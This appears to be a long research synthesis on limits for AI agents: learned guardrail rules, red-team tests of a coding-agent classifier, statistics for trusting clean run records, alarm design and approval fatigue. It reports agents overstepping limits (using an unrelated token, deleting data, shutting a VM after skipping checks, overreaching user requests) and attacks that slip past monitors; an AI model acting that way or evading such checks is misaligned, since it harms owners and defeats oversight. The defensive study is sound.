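AgentGuard's test was stronger because it used different tasks from the ones that produced the rules. But all the tasks came from one collection and had similar kinds of planted problems. The results show that the rules work on new examples of familiar failures, which is useful because agents do repeat failures, such as searching for other credentials after a login error. The test didn't measure how well the rules would work on unfamiliar failures.

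SHE learned from 15 tasks, each with one normal version and five versions under attack. It kept a change only if safety improved and the agent remained at least as useful. Qu and colleagues then tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests not used in the learning. The harm score fell from 19.8% before learning to 9.8% after.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by another team, reports less favourable results for SHE. The team compared SHE with SafeHarness, a fixed set of safety controls, and with its own learning system. Two-thirds of the 300 held-out cases came from scenarios that had not appeared during learning.

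| System | Unsafe outcomes during learning | Unsafe outcomes on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| SafeHarness (fixed) | 40.4% | 27.7% |
| SHE (learns) | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| SafeCoEvo (learns) | 14.0% | 7.7% |

SHE did much better than the fixed controls while it was learning, but no better on the held-out cases. Cheng and colleagues had modified it to update after every task, which may have hurt its performance. Their own system's result suggests that learned limits can work in new scenarios, but they had a stake in that result, and nobody else has yet repeated it.

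A test is more convincing when an outside group keeps the cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen.

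The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, which is a reason to rerun old tests after every change. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic couldn't have fitted its changes to the second set, so the improvement must extend beyond the attacks it had seen. But the same company made both sets, so the two may have been similar. The attacks were also more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7% is not the miss rate in normal use. Anthropic didn't report whether the changes increased false blocks.

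Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The same upload can be routine in a private repository but a leak in a public one, and broader bans would have stopped both.

### Does the content of the rules matter?

AgentGuard's experiment compared 15 learned rules with no rules, so it can't show whether the agent improved because of the rules' specific content or because it had read several reminders to be careful. To find out, researchers would need to give another group of agents the same amount of general safety advice.

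According to Dai and Wang, *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that coding agents do better when told what not to do than when told what to do. This supports having a DoNot field, but it doesn't show that the prohibitions need to come from failure records.

SHE's results give a better idea of how much learning adds. Without protection, 34.6% of attacks succeeded. A prompt with general safety instructions reduced this to 28.5%. SHE reduced it to 8.6% before learning anything, and to 5.5% after 20 rounds of learning. The researchers' initial design therefore accounted for 26 of the 29 percentage points of improvement.

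Learning made a bigger difference to the agent's usefulness. The starting version lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 38.7% to 33.5%, and learning raised it to 47.6%. In this experiment, software helped most by making handwritten limits interfere less with normal work.

The effect of written rules also varies between agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a file of rules with four coding agents. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, lost a third of its score. Where a separate program also enforced the limits, agents tried to cross them in five of 90 steps, and the program blocked all five attempts. The study was too small to establish how often agents would cross them without enforcement.

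Owners should therefore turn a learned instruction into an enforced limit where they can. For example, the host could enforce AgentGuard's rule about previewing the files by refusing any deletion that doesn't match a recent preview. But software like this can't easily determine whether a code change is "unrelated cleanup", so a rule against that may have to remain an instruction or be checked by a model-based monitor.

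### Learning from normal runs

Software can also learn limits from runs that went well, then flag or block anything unusual. *AgentGuardian* (2026) presents a system that learns policies from runs already confirmed to be safe and enforces them while the agent runs. The policies restrict what an agent can send to each tool and the order in which it can use the tools. Such a policy might have stopped Microsoft's agent from shutting down a virtual machine after completing only three of its five safety checks.

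The software company Optimizely offers a similar feature for agents on its platform, which takes effect in three stages. According to Optimizely's *Configure Execution Guardrails*, the software only observes the first 20 successful runs. During the next 30, it warns the user about unusual ones. After that, it can stop runs that differ sharply from what it has learned. Users can adjust its sensitivity and exclude unrepresentative runs from what it learns.

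With this approach, the software can learn before anything goes wrong, because it learns from successful runs, which most agents produce far more often than failures. It can also catch a hazard that nobody has listed, if the hazard looks unusual. Such a system might have flagged the PocketOS agent's use of a token from an unrelated file.

But unusual actions aren't always harmful. If an agent does something legitimate in only 2% of its runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't do it in the first 50. The software may then block that action the first time it occurs. A job that runs once a quarter is especially likely to be wrongly blocked this way.

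Harmful actions can also look normal. When the storage agent deletes the wrong volume, it uses the same tools in the same order as when it deletes the right one, and the run finishes without an error. Nobody may notice the mistake for months, and by then the software may have learned to treat that run as normal. Limits learned from normal runs could stop the agent from deleting a hundred volumes in an hour, but the owner still needs the record of volumes employees asked to have back to learn which ones the agent shouldn't delete.

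## How many clean runs justify loosening a limit?

An agent's owner needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in a thousand runs. She needs ten times as many to show a rate ten times lower. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble future work and that someone would have noticed any failure. These assumptions often don't hold for agents. Some statistical methods can draw stronger conclusions from limited data, but they add assumptions.

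### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

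Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs**

This approximation is called the rule of three. The table uses the exact equation, which matters for short records.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
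| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the 25.9% figure to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. In the permission system they built at the company Pheo, the owner states how much risk she accepts, and the software calculates how many clean approvals that requires. By their calculation, owners' stated policies would require 3 to 15 times as much evidence as the ten-approval rule does.

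### The storage agent's clean record

Suppose the company wants its storage agent to handle 10,000 deletions a month and to make them permanent without the 100-day delay. The loss budget covers ten wrong deletions, so the failure rate must not exceed 0.1%.

After 1,000 clean deletions, the rate of wrong deletions may still be as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 deletions a month, that would mean 30 wrong deletions and a loss of up to $150,000, three times the budget. The owner needs about 3,000 clean deletions to bring the highest plausible rate down to 0.1%.

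Even then, the agent is within budget only on average. With a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, it would make more than ten mistakes in about 42% of months. To stay within budget in 95% of months, it would have to average no more than 6.2 mistakes a month, and showing that takes nearly 4,900 clean deletions.

A good agent can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half of what the owner allows, it has only a 22% chance of making 3,000 deletions without a mistake. The owner can decide in advance to accept one mistake, but she then needs about 4,700 deletions in total, or 6,300 if she accepts two.

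She can get most of what she wants with less evidence if she keeps the delay. A mistake caught in time costs about $250 instead of $5,000, so the budget would allow a failure rate of 2%, and about 150 clean deletions would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than that. Volumes that hold data used once a year would still need separate treatment.

She can also gather evidence without deleting anything. At the current limit of about 60 new labels a month, collecting 3,000 results would take 50 months. If the agent instead lists the volumes it would delete, the employees who own them can check the list as quickly as their time allows.

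### Where the assumptions break

The runs must be independent. If the agent deletes 50 volumes together because their names start with the same word, it has made one decision, not 50. Three thousand clean deletions in batches of 50 are only 60 decisions, so as many as 5% of batches could still be wrong, and each bad batch could cost $250,000.

AI companies' own reports have this problem too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so the attempts can't count as independent trials. If a company reports a 0% failure rate without the number of trials, readers can't tell which failure rates the result rules out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, further clean results can eventually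 reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in the software, because a long clean record could also come from testing nearly the same thing over and over. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults.

The system must stay the same across the clean runs, since a new model may fail where the old one didn't. Evidence from before a change still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars in which 1,000 clean trials under old conditions raised confidence from 84% to 90%.

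The tested tasks must resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Failures may also cluster on particular inputs. When *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of templated questions, a few inputs accounted for a large share of a language model's failures. Three thousand clean deletions of old test volumes are therefore weak evidence about how the agent will handle finance volumes. The owner should sample at random from the volumes the agent will actually face, and keep a separate count for any department where mistakes would be especially harmful.

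Finally, the calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. A deletion by the storage agent can't count as clean until at least three months have passed. If people notice only 40% of wrong deletions, the owner needs 3,000 ÷ 0.4 = 7,500 deletions that appear clean to support the same conclusion.

### A miss rate from 52 cases

The same uncertainty affects a measured error rate. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, or about nine. A 95% interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

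**(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here m is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval is (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074, or roughly 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted 100 such actions in a year, the classifier might let through anywhere from 9 to 30 of them. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases.

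Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7%, with a much narrower interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. But Anthropic generated these attempts, so the narrower interval doesn't reduce the uncertainty about an agent's real mistakes.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a revised limit is better than the old one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. Testing both limits on the same tasks can help, because the tester can then look only at the tasks where the results differ.

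### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million is too many. Critical computers in airliners often have to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini report that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Testing can't show that a program has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993) considered this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single copy of the program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

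Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In their data from an experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

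Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the one it removed.

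They also work out what someone with no earlier knowledge of a program should conclude from a clean record:

**chance of a further clean period = clean period so far ÷ (clean period so far + further period)**

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same formula, after 3,000 clean deletions, the storage agent has only a 23% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a mistake.

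A second monitor helps less than it seems to. Two monitors that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss only 2.9% if their misses were independent. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two monitors built on similar AI models could likewise miss the same dangerous actions.

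Testing faster than real use can sometimes help. A program that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could reach the airliner standard after about 16 days of testing. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software marks the results correctly. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

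Suppose one volume in a million holds data whose loss would bankrupt the storage agent's company. The owner would need three million clean deletions to show that the agent makes this mistake less than once in a million deletions. At 10,000 deletions a month, that would take 25 years. She has to prevent the loss another way, such as by keeping separate copies of the data. Similarly, in Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of the 33 kinds of action never become automatic, however clean the agent's record.

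### Forecasting from near-failures

An agent that passes a test may have come close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these close calls to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger group will be. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves on each test request, for example by running the request many times.
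2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

If the points fall on a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the requests become ten times rarer. In this invented example for the storage agent, it shrinks by a third each time.

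| How rare the volume is | −ln p | Chance of a wrong deletion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

The owner could learn by testing 1,000 volumes that the riskiest of a month's 10,000 volumes would have nearly a 5% chance of being wrongly deleted.

The method doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, so its accuracy has to be measured. Jones and colleagues asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions under different system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage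 points. This second test is closer to what an agent does, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that the test includes the kinds of request that will cause the most trouble. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

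One proposal is to train the system so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on rare traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's performance. However, the agent was not a language model and had no real tools.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

If a monitor scores each action for risk, the owner must choose the score at which the host blocks an action. Two methods let her choose this threshold with a statistical guarantee. Both start from a sample of actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and count how many harmful ones each possible threshold would let through.

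Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold that satisfies:

**(harmful actions let through + 1) ÷ (actions in the sample + 1) ≤ permitted rate**

The guarantee is that, on average, the chance of the next action being harmful and getting through is no higher than the permitted rate. It requires exchangeability, meaning the new action could equally well have been one of those in the sample.

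*Learn then Test* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The owner treats each threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. In a version that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes, she tests the strictest threshold first, then moves to looser ones and stops at the first that fails. She can then have a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, that the last threshold to pass keeps the true failure rate within the permitted rate, as long as the sampled actions are independent and come from the same source as future ones. If she instead tested 100 unsafe thresholds separately at 95% confidence, about five might pass by luck.

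Suppose the storage agent's owner has 5,000 checked volumes and permits a rate of 0.1%. The mistakes in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Wrong deletions let through | Learn then Test | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.4 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.6 | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| 0.8 | 9 | Not tested | Fails |

She would choose 0.4 with Learn then Test and 0.6 with conformal risk control, because the two methods give different guarantees. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would make three or fewer mistakes in 5,000 deletions about a quarter of the time, so three mistakes are too many for Learn then Test to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. When a threshold lets no mistakes through, Learn then Test gives the same answer as the rule of three and needs 2,995 checked volumes, while conformal risk control needs 999.

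Both guarantees hold even if the monitor is poor, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains for this kind of method. A poor monitor only makes the threshold stricter and causes more false blocks.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone by tapping and typing. A trained model scores each proposed action. If the score is above the threshold, a second model decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user. Because actions within a task depend on each other, Feng and colleagues split their data by stretches of activity instead of by single actions.

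They say a 1% setting keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself, but their formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including blocked ones. If the system allowed only a fifth of proposed actions, up to 5% of the allowed actions could be harmful.

An overall rate can also hide the failures that matter most. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which hidden text changes part of an agent's tool call. A changed payment account matters more than a changed sentence in an email. In their tests, about 12% of fields set a recipient or other target, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in 8% of those fields. On one set of attacks, a system with a 10% limit had 2.9% violations overall but let through every attack on a target field.

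Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit, violations in target fields stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models. But usefulness scores were only 9.4% to 14.9%, while one of the single-threshold methods scored 23.3% to 43.0% but broke the limit. The test was also easier than real use, because the risk score was computed with access to the attacker's text.

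Credentials were too rare for this approach. The samples contained at most 22 credential fields, so the lowest rate the method could guarantee averaged 6.7% for one model and 63.6% for another. The storage agent's owner would have the same problem with a department that owns only 20 volumes.

### Widening a limit in steps

An owner can also let the agent do slightly more each time its record improves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a plan, called "confidence bootstrapping", for self-driving cars. A company starts with a small deployment, and each period of safe driving supports a prediction about the next, larger deployment.

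The storage agent's owner could choose each batch so that, at the highest plausible failure rate, the agent would make ten wrong permanent deletions on average.

| Clean deletions so far | Highest plausible failure rate | Next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 38 |
| 48 | 6.1% | 165 |
| 213 | 1.4% | 716 |
| 929 | 0.32% | 3,106 |
| 4,035 | 0.07% | 10,000 |

If every batch is clean, she reaches 10,000 in five steps. She must wait 100 days after each batch to find out whether it was clean, so this takes at least 500 days. The batches also have to be alike. If she starts with the volumes she considers safest, she can't rely on the early results to predict the later ones.

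SafeOpt is an algorithm for settings that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed. It starts from a setting known to be safe and predicts the results of nearby settings, with a margin of error for each. It tries a setting only if the worst result within that margin would still be safe. Each result narrows the margins, which allows it to try settings further out. With high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting, and it gets close to the best one it can reach safely from its starting point.

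The guarantee depends on smoothness, meaning that a small change in the setting can't change the result by more than a known amount. Suppose a higher daily cap causes more mistakes because employees have less time to object. The owner has shown that the failure rate is at most 0.06% at 100 deletions a day. If she knows that each extra 50 deletions a day adds at most 0.01 percentage points, she can safely try 300 a day, where the rate would be at most 0.1%. If tests at 300 show a rate of at most 0.08%, she can try 400.

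But she needs a basis for the 0.01 figure, and the guarantee fails if that figure is too low. She also can't use the method to decide which volumes to delete, because the risk doesn't change smoothly from one volume to the next.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a different algorithm adjusted eight parameters attached to a small Qwen language model. The goal was to make the model's answers more helpful while keeping harmfulness under a limit throughout training. In three runs, no version of the model that the algorithm tried broke the limit. The feedback came from simulated judges, and the model only answered prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent with tools could explore as safely.

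### Checking the results as they arrive

An owner who keeps looking at the results can eventually get the answer she wants by luck. Suppose she plans to loosen the limit after 3,000 clean deletions and restarts the count after every mistake. An agent that fails on exactly 0.1% of deletions has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and it will eventually pass if she keeps restarting the count.

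The batches in the table above avoid this problem if she abandons the plan at the first mistake. But even a good agent eventually makes mistakes, so she needs a rule for continuing after one. Learn then Test in its usual form doesn't provide that rule. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the method's calculations are invalid if the results influence when the tester stops.

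A sequential test stays valid however often the owner checks the results. In one kind, she starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's failure rate is 0.1% or more. Each clean deletion multiplies her money by 1.0008, and each mistake multiplies it by 0.2. These odds are fair if the rate is exactly 0.1% and unfavourable to her if it is higher, so if the rate is 0.1% or more, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to reject the claim once the money reaches $1 divided by the permitted chance of error.

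With no mistakes, she reaches $20 after about 3,740 clean deletions, compared with 2,995 for a single test at a fixed time. She needs about 750 more deletions, but she can check the results every day and continue after a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to about 5,750 clean deletions, and two raise it to about 7,760.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that also let the tester use earlier results to decide what to test next. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) keeps a separate running bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds that decide when a language model may act. According to *Physical AI*, one sequential test for comparing robot controllers needed up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives with the same accuracy.

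*E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea within a single agent run. After each step, a model scores how well the run is going, and the software calculates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20, it should wrongly flag at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that in practice this guarantee holds only with high probability, depending on the past runs used for calibration.

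## When should a limit alert a person and when should it block the action?

A limit should alert a person only if that person can do something useful in time. Process plants already apply this test to their alarms. Few permission prompts from AI agents would pass it, and people approve nearly all of them. If an agent can cause harm faster than a person can react, software has to block or delay the action.

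### What counts as an alarm

The main guidance on plant alarms is in two documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry group, published the first edition of its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and the fourth in December 2024 (Plant & Works Engineering, *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems*, 2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The international standard IEC 62682 is almost identical to ISA-18.2, according to Dunn and Sands, who both help lead the ISA committee (*How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program*, 2020).

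ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible sign of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", a definition that ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats. A signal that needs no response is therefore not an alarm, however interesting it may be. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a guide from a maker of control systems, sorts signals like this:

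| | The operator must act | For information only |
|---|---|---|
| Something abnormal | Alarm | Alert |
| Something expected | Prompt | Message |

Many plants have too many alarms because control software makes them easy to add. An engineer can switch on about a dozen alarms for one temperature sensor by ticking boxes, according to Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*. The excess alarms make emergencies harder for operators to handle. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*.

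### How plants review their alarms

Alarm rationalization is the documented review of each alarm for whether it is needed, what response it calls for, and its setting and priority. A team of four or five people, including engineers and operators from different shifts, takes the alarms one at a time. Rockwell Automation describes these main steps:

1. Check that the alarm is valid. It must show something abnormal that a person has to act on, and no other alarm should show the same thing.
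2. State what will happen if nobody acts. A consequence that depends on further failures doesn't count.
3. List the likely causes, the other readings that would confirm the problem, and the action that corrects it. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't count as an action.
4. Work out the time available, from the moment the alarm sounds to the last moment when the action would still prevent the consequence.
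5. Set the priority, based on how bad the consequence is and how soon it would follow.
6. Choose the setting at which the alarm sounds. It must be far enough from the danger to leave time to respond, but not so close to normal operation that ordinary variation sets it off.

If an alarm fails any of the first four steps, the team removes it and records the reason. If the only problem is that the operator would have too little time to respond, the team replaces the alarm with an automatic response. In Rockwell Automation's example, the team must treat an alarm for a fatal accident less than five minutes away as invalid and redesign it, rather than give it top priority.

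Rationalization usually cuts the number of alarms in a system by 50–75%, according to Hollifield, whose company does this work. But a team can remove too many. Dunn and Sands write that one of them saw reportable incidents at a former employer after a well-known contractor removed critical alarms.

Even a well-chosen alarm reduces risk only modestly. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for British inspectors, normally allows a plant to count an alarm plus an operator's response as reducing the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims a larger reduction must meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems, which also covers automatic shutdowns.

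### How many alarms a person can handle

To respond to an alarm, an operator has to notice it, find the cause, decide what to do, act, and check whether it worked. Hollifield considers one alarm every ten minutes acceptable alongside an operator's other duties, and two the most an operator can manage. ISA and EEMUA use similar figures. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists targets of less than 1% of the time in flood and a mix of about 80% low-, 15% medium- and 5% high-priority alarms.

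A low average alarm rate can hide short floods of alarms. In an example from Hollifield, a plant averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, slightly less than one every ten minutes. But two floods, lasting 40 and 30 minutes, produced 118 and 134 alarms. If an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes, the operators probably missed 182 of those 252.

VanCamp (2016), a voting member of the ISA committee, writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research.

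Some experiments suggest that the targets are cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two that Louisiana State University ran for an industry consortium. In the first, students working on a simulated pipeline responded as quickly when they got ten alarms in ten minutes as when they got one, but more slowly when they got 20.

In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers handled alarms at higher rates for an hour. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a backlog built up. The operators kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

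These participants only had to answer alarms, so an operator with other work would fall behind sooner. The time an alarm takes also depends on the problem. An operator can restart a stopped pump quickly, but may need much longer to find out why a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full.

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its figures are for large plants with a central control room and that other industries need to work out their own. So an agent's owner should measure how long her own reviewers take. If finding out whether anybody needs a storage volume takes an hour of phone calls, a reviewer can check about eight volumes a day.

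### When an alarm comes too late

Suppose the storage agent's deletions are permanent, so its owner can accept at most ten unchecked ones. She wants an alarm that lets her stop the agent before it reaches ten. The agent keeps deleting while she responds, so:

**latest alarm setting = cap − deletions made during the response time**

If the agent deletes a volume every two minutes and she needs ten minutes to notice the alarm and act, it will delete five more in that time. The alarm must sound by the fifth deletion.

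| Speed of deletion | Deletions in ten minutes | Latest alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes | 1 | Ninth deletion |
| One every two minutes | 5 | Fifth deletion |
| One a minute | 10 | None works |
| One a second | 600 | None works |

Even an alarm at the first deletion is early enough only if the agent takes at least 67 seconds per deletion. At one deletion a second, the agent could delete 600 volumes before the owner acted, at a cost of up to $3 million. No alarm setting can prevent this, so the host has to block or delay the deletions. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was also too fast for an alarm to help.

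Ten minutes is realistic only while the owner is at her desk. If the agent runs overnight and nobody checks it for eight hours, at one deletion every two minutes it can make 240 deletions. She should base her calculation on the longest time an alarm might go unanswered.

The alarm setting also has to be outside the normal range. If she usually has six unchecked deletions, an alarm at five would sound all the time and she would learn to ignore it. She could limit the agent to one deletion every ten minutes, which would let her set the alarm as late as the ninth unchecked deletion. The host should still refuse the eleventh in case she misses the alarm.

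A 100-day delay gives people far more time to correct a wrong deletion, but each mistake can still cost $250. Six hundred mistakes would cost $150,000, three times the monthly budget, so a fast agent needs an automatic cap even when its owner can undo every deletion.

### Approval prompts as alarms

Unlike an alarm, a permission prompt makes the agent wait for an answer. If nobody responds, the work stops and no harm follows. Harm comes when somebody approves a dangerous action without looking. The person reviewing a prompt should therefore ask what could happen if the user approves it unread, rather than what could happen if nobody responds.

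Most permission prompts fail the test of validity. A coding agent asks before running routine commands that the user already expects, and it uses the same kind of box to ask about dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, a developer can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. By comparison, Hollifield's acceptable rate for a plant operator, whose job is to watch the plant, works out to about 50 alarms in an eight-hour shift.

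Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most permission requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described approval fatigue, saying they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. An owner who removes a prompt because people always approve it may therefore be mistaking fatigue for trust.

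The wording of an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

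An attacker could also cause approval fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate such attacks.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

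The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

By HSE's measure, the testers reduced the risk by a factor of about 1.2 and the classifier reduced it by a factor of about nine. Both are below the factor of ten that a plant may claim for a well-managed alarm.

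The 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer guarding her company's live database would probably look more carefully than they did. The test also favored the classifier, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent.

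In an independent study, people did much better but still let many unwanted actions through. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, but 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

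Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone can't explain the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones.

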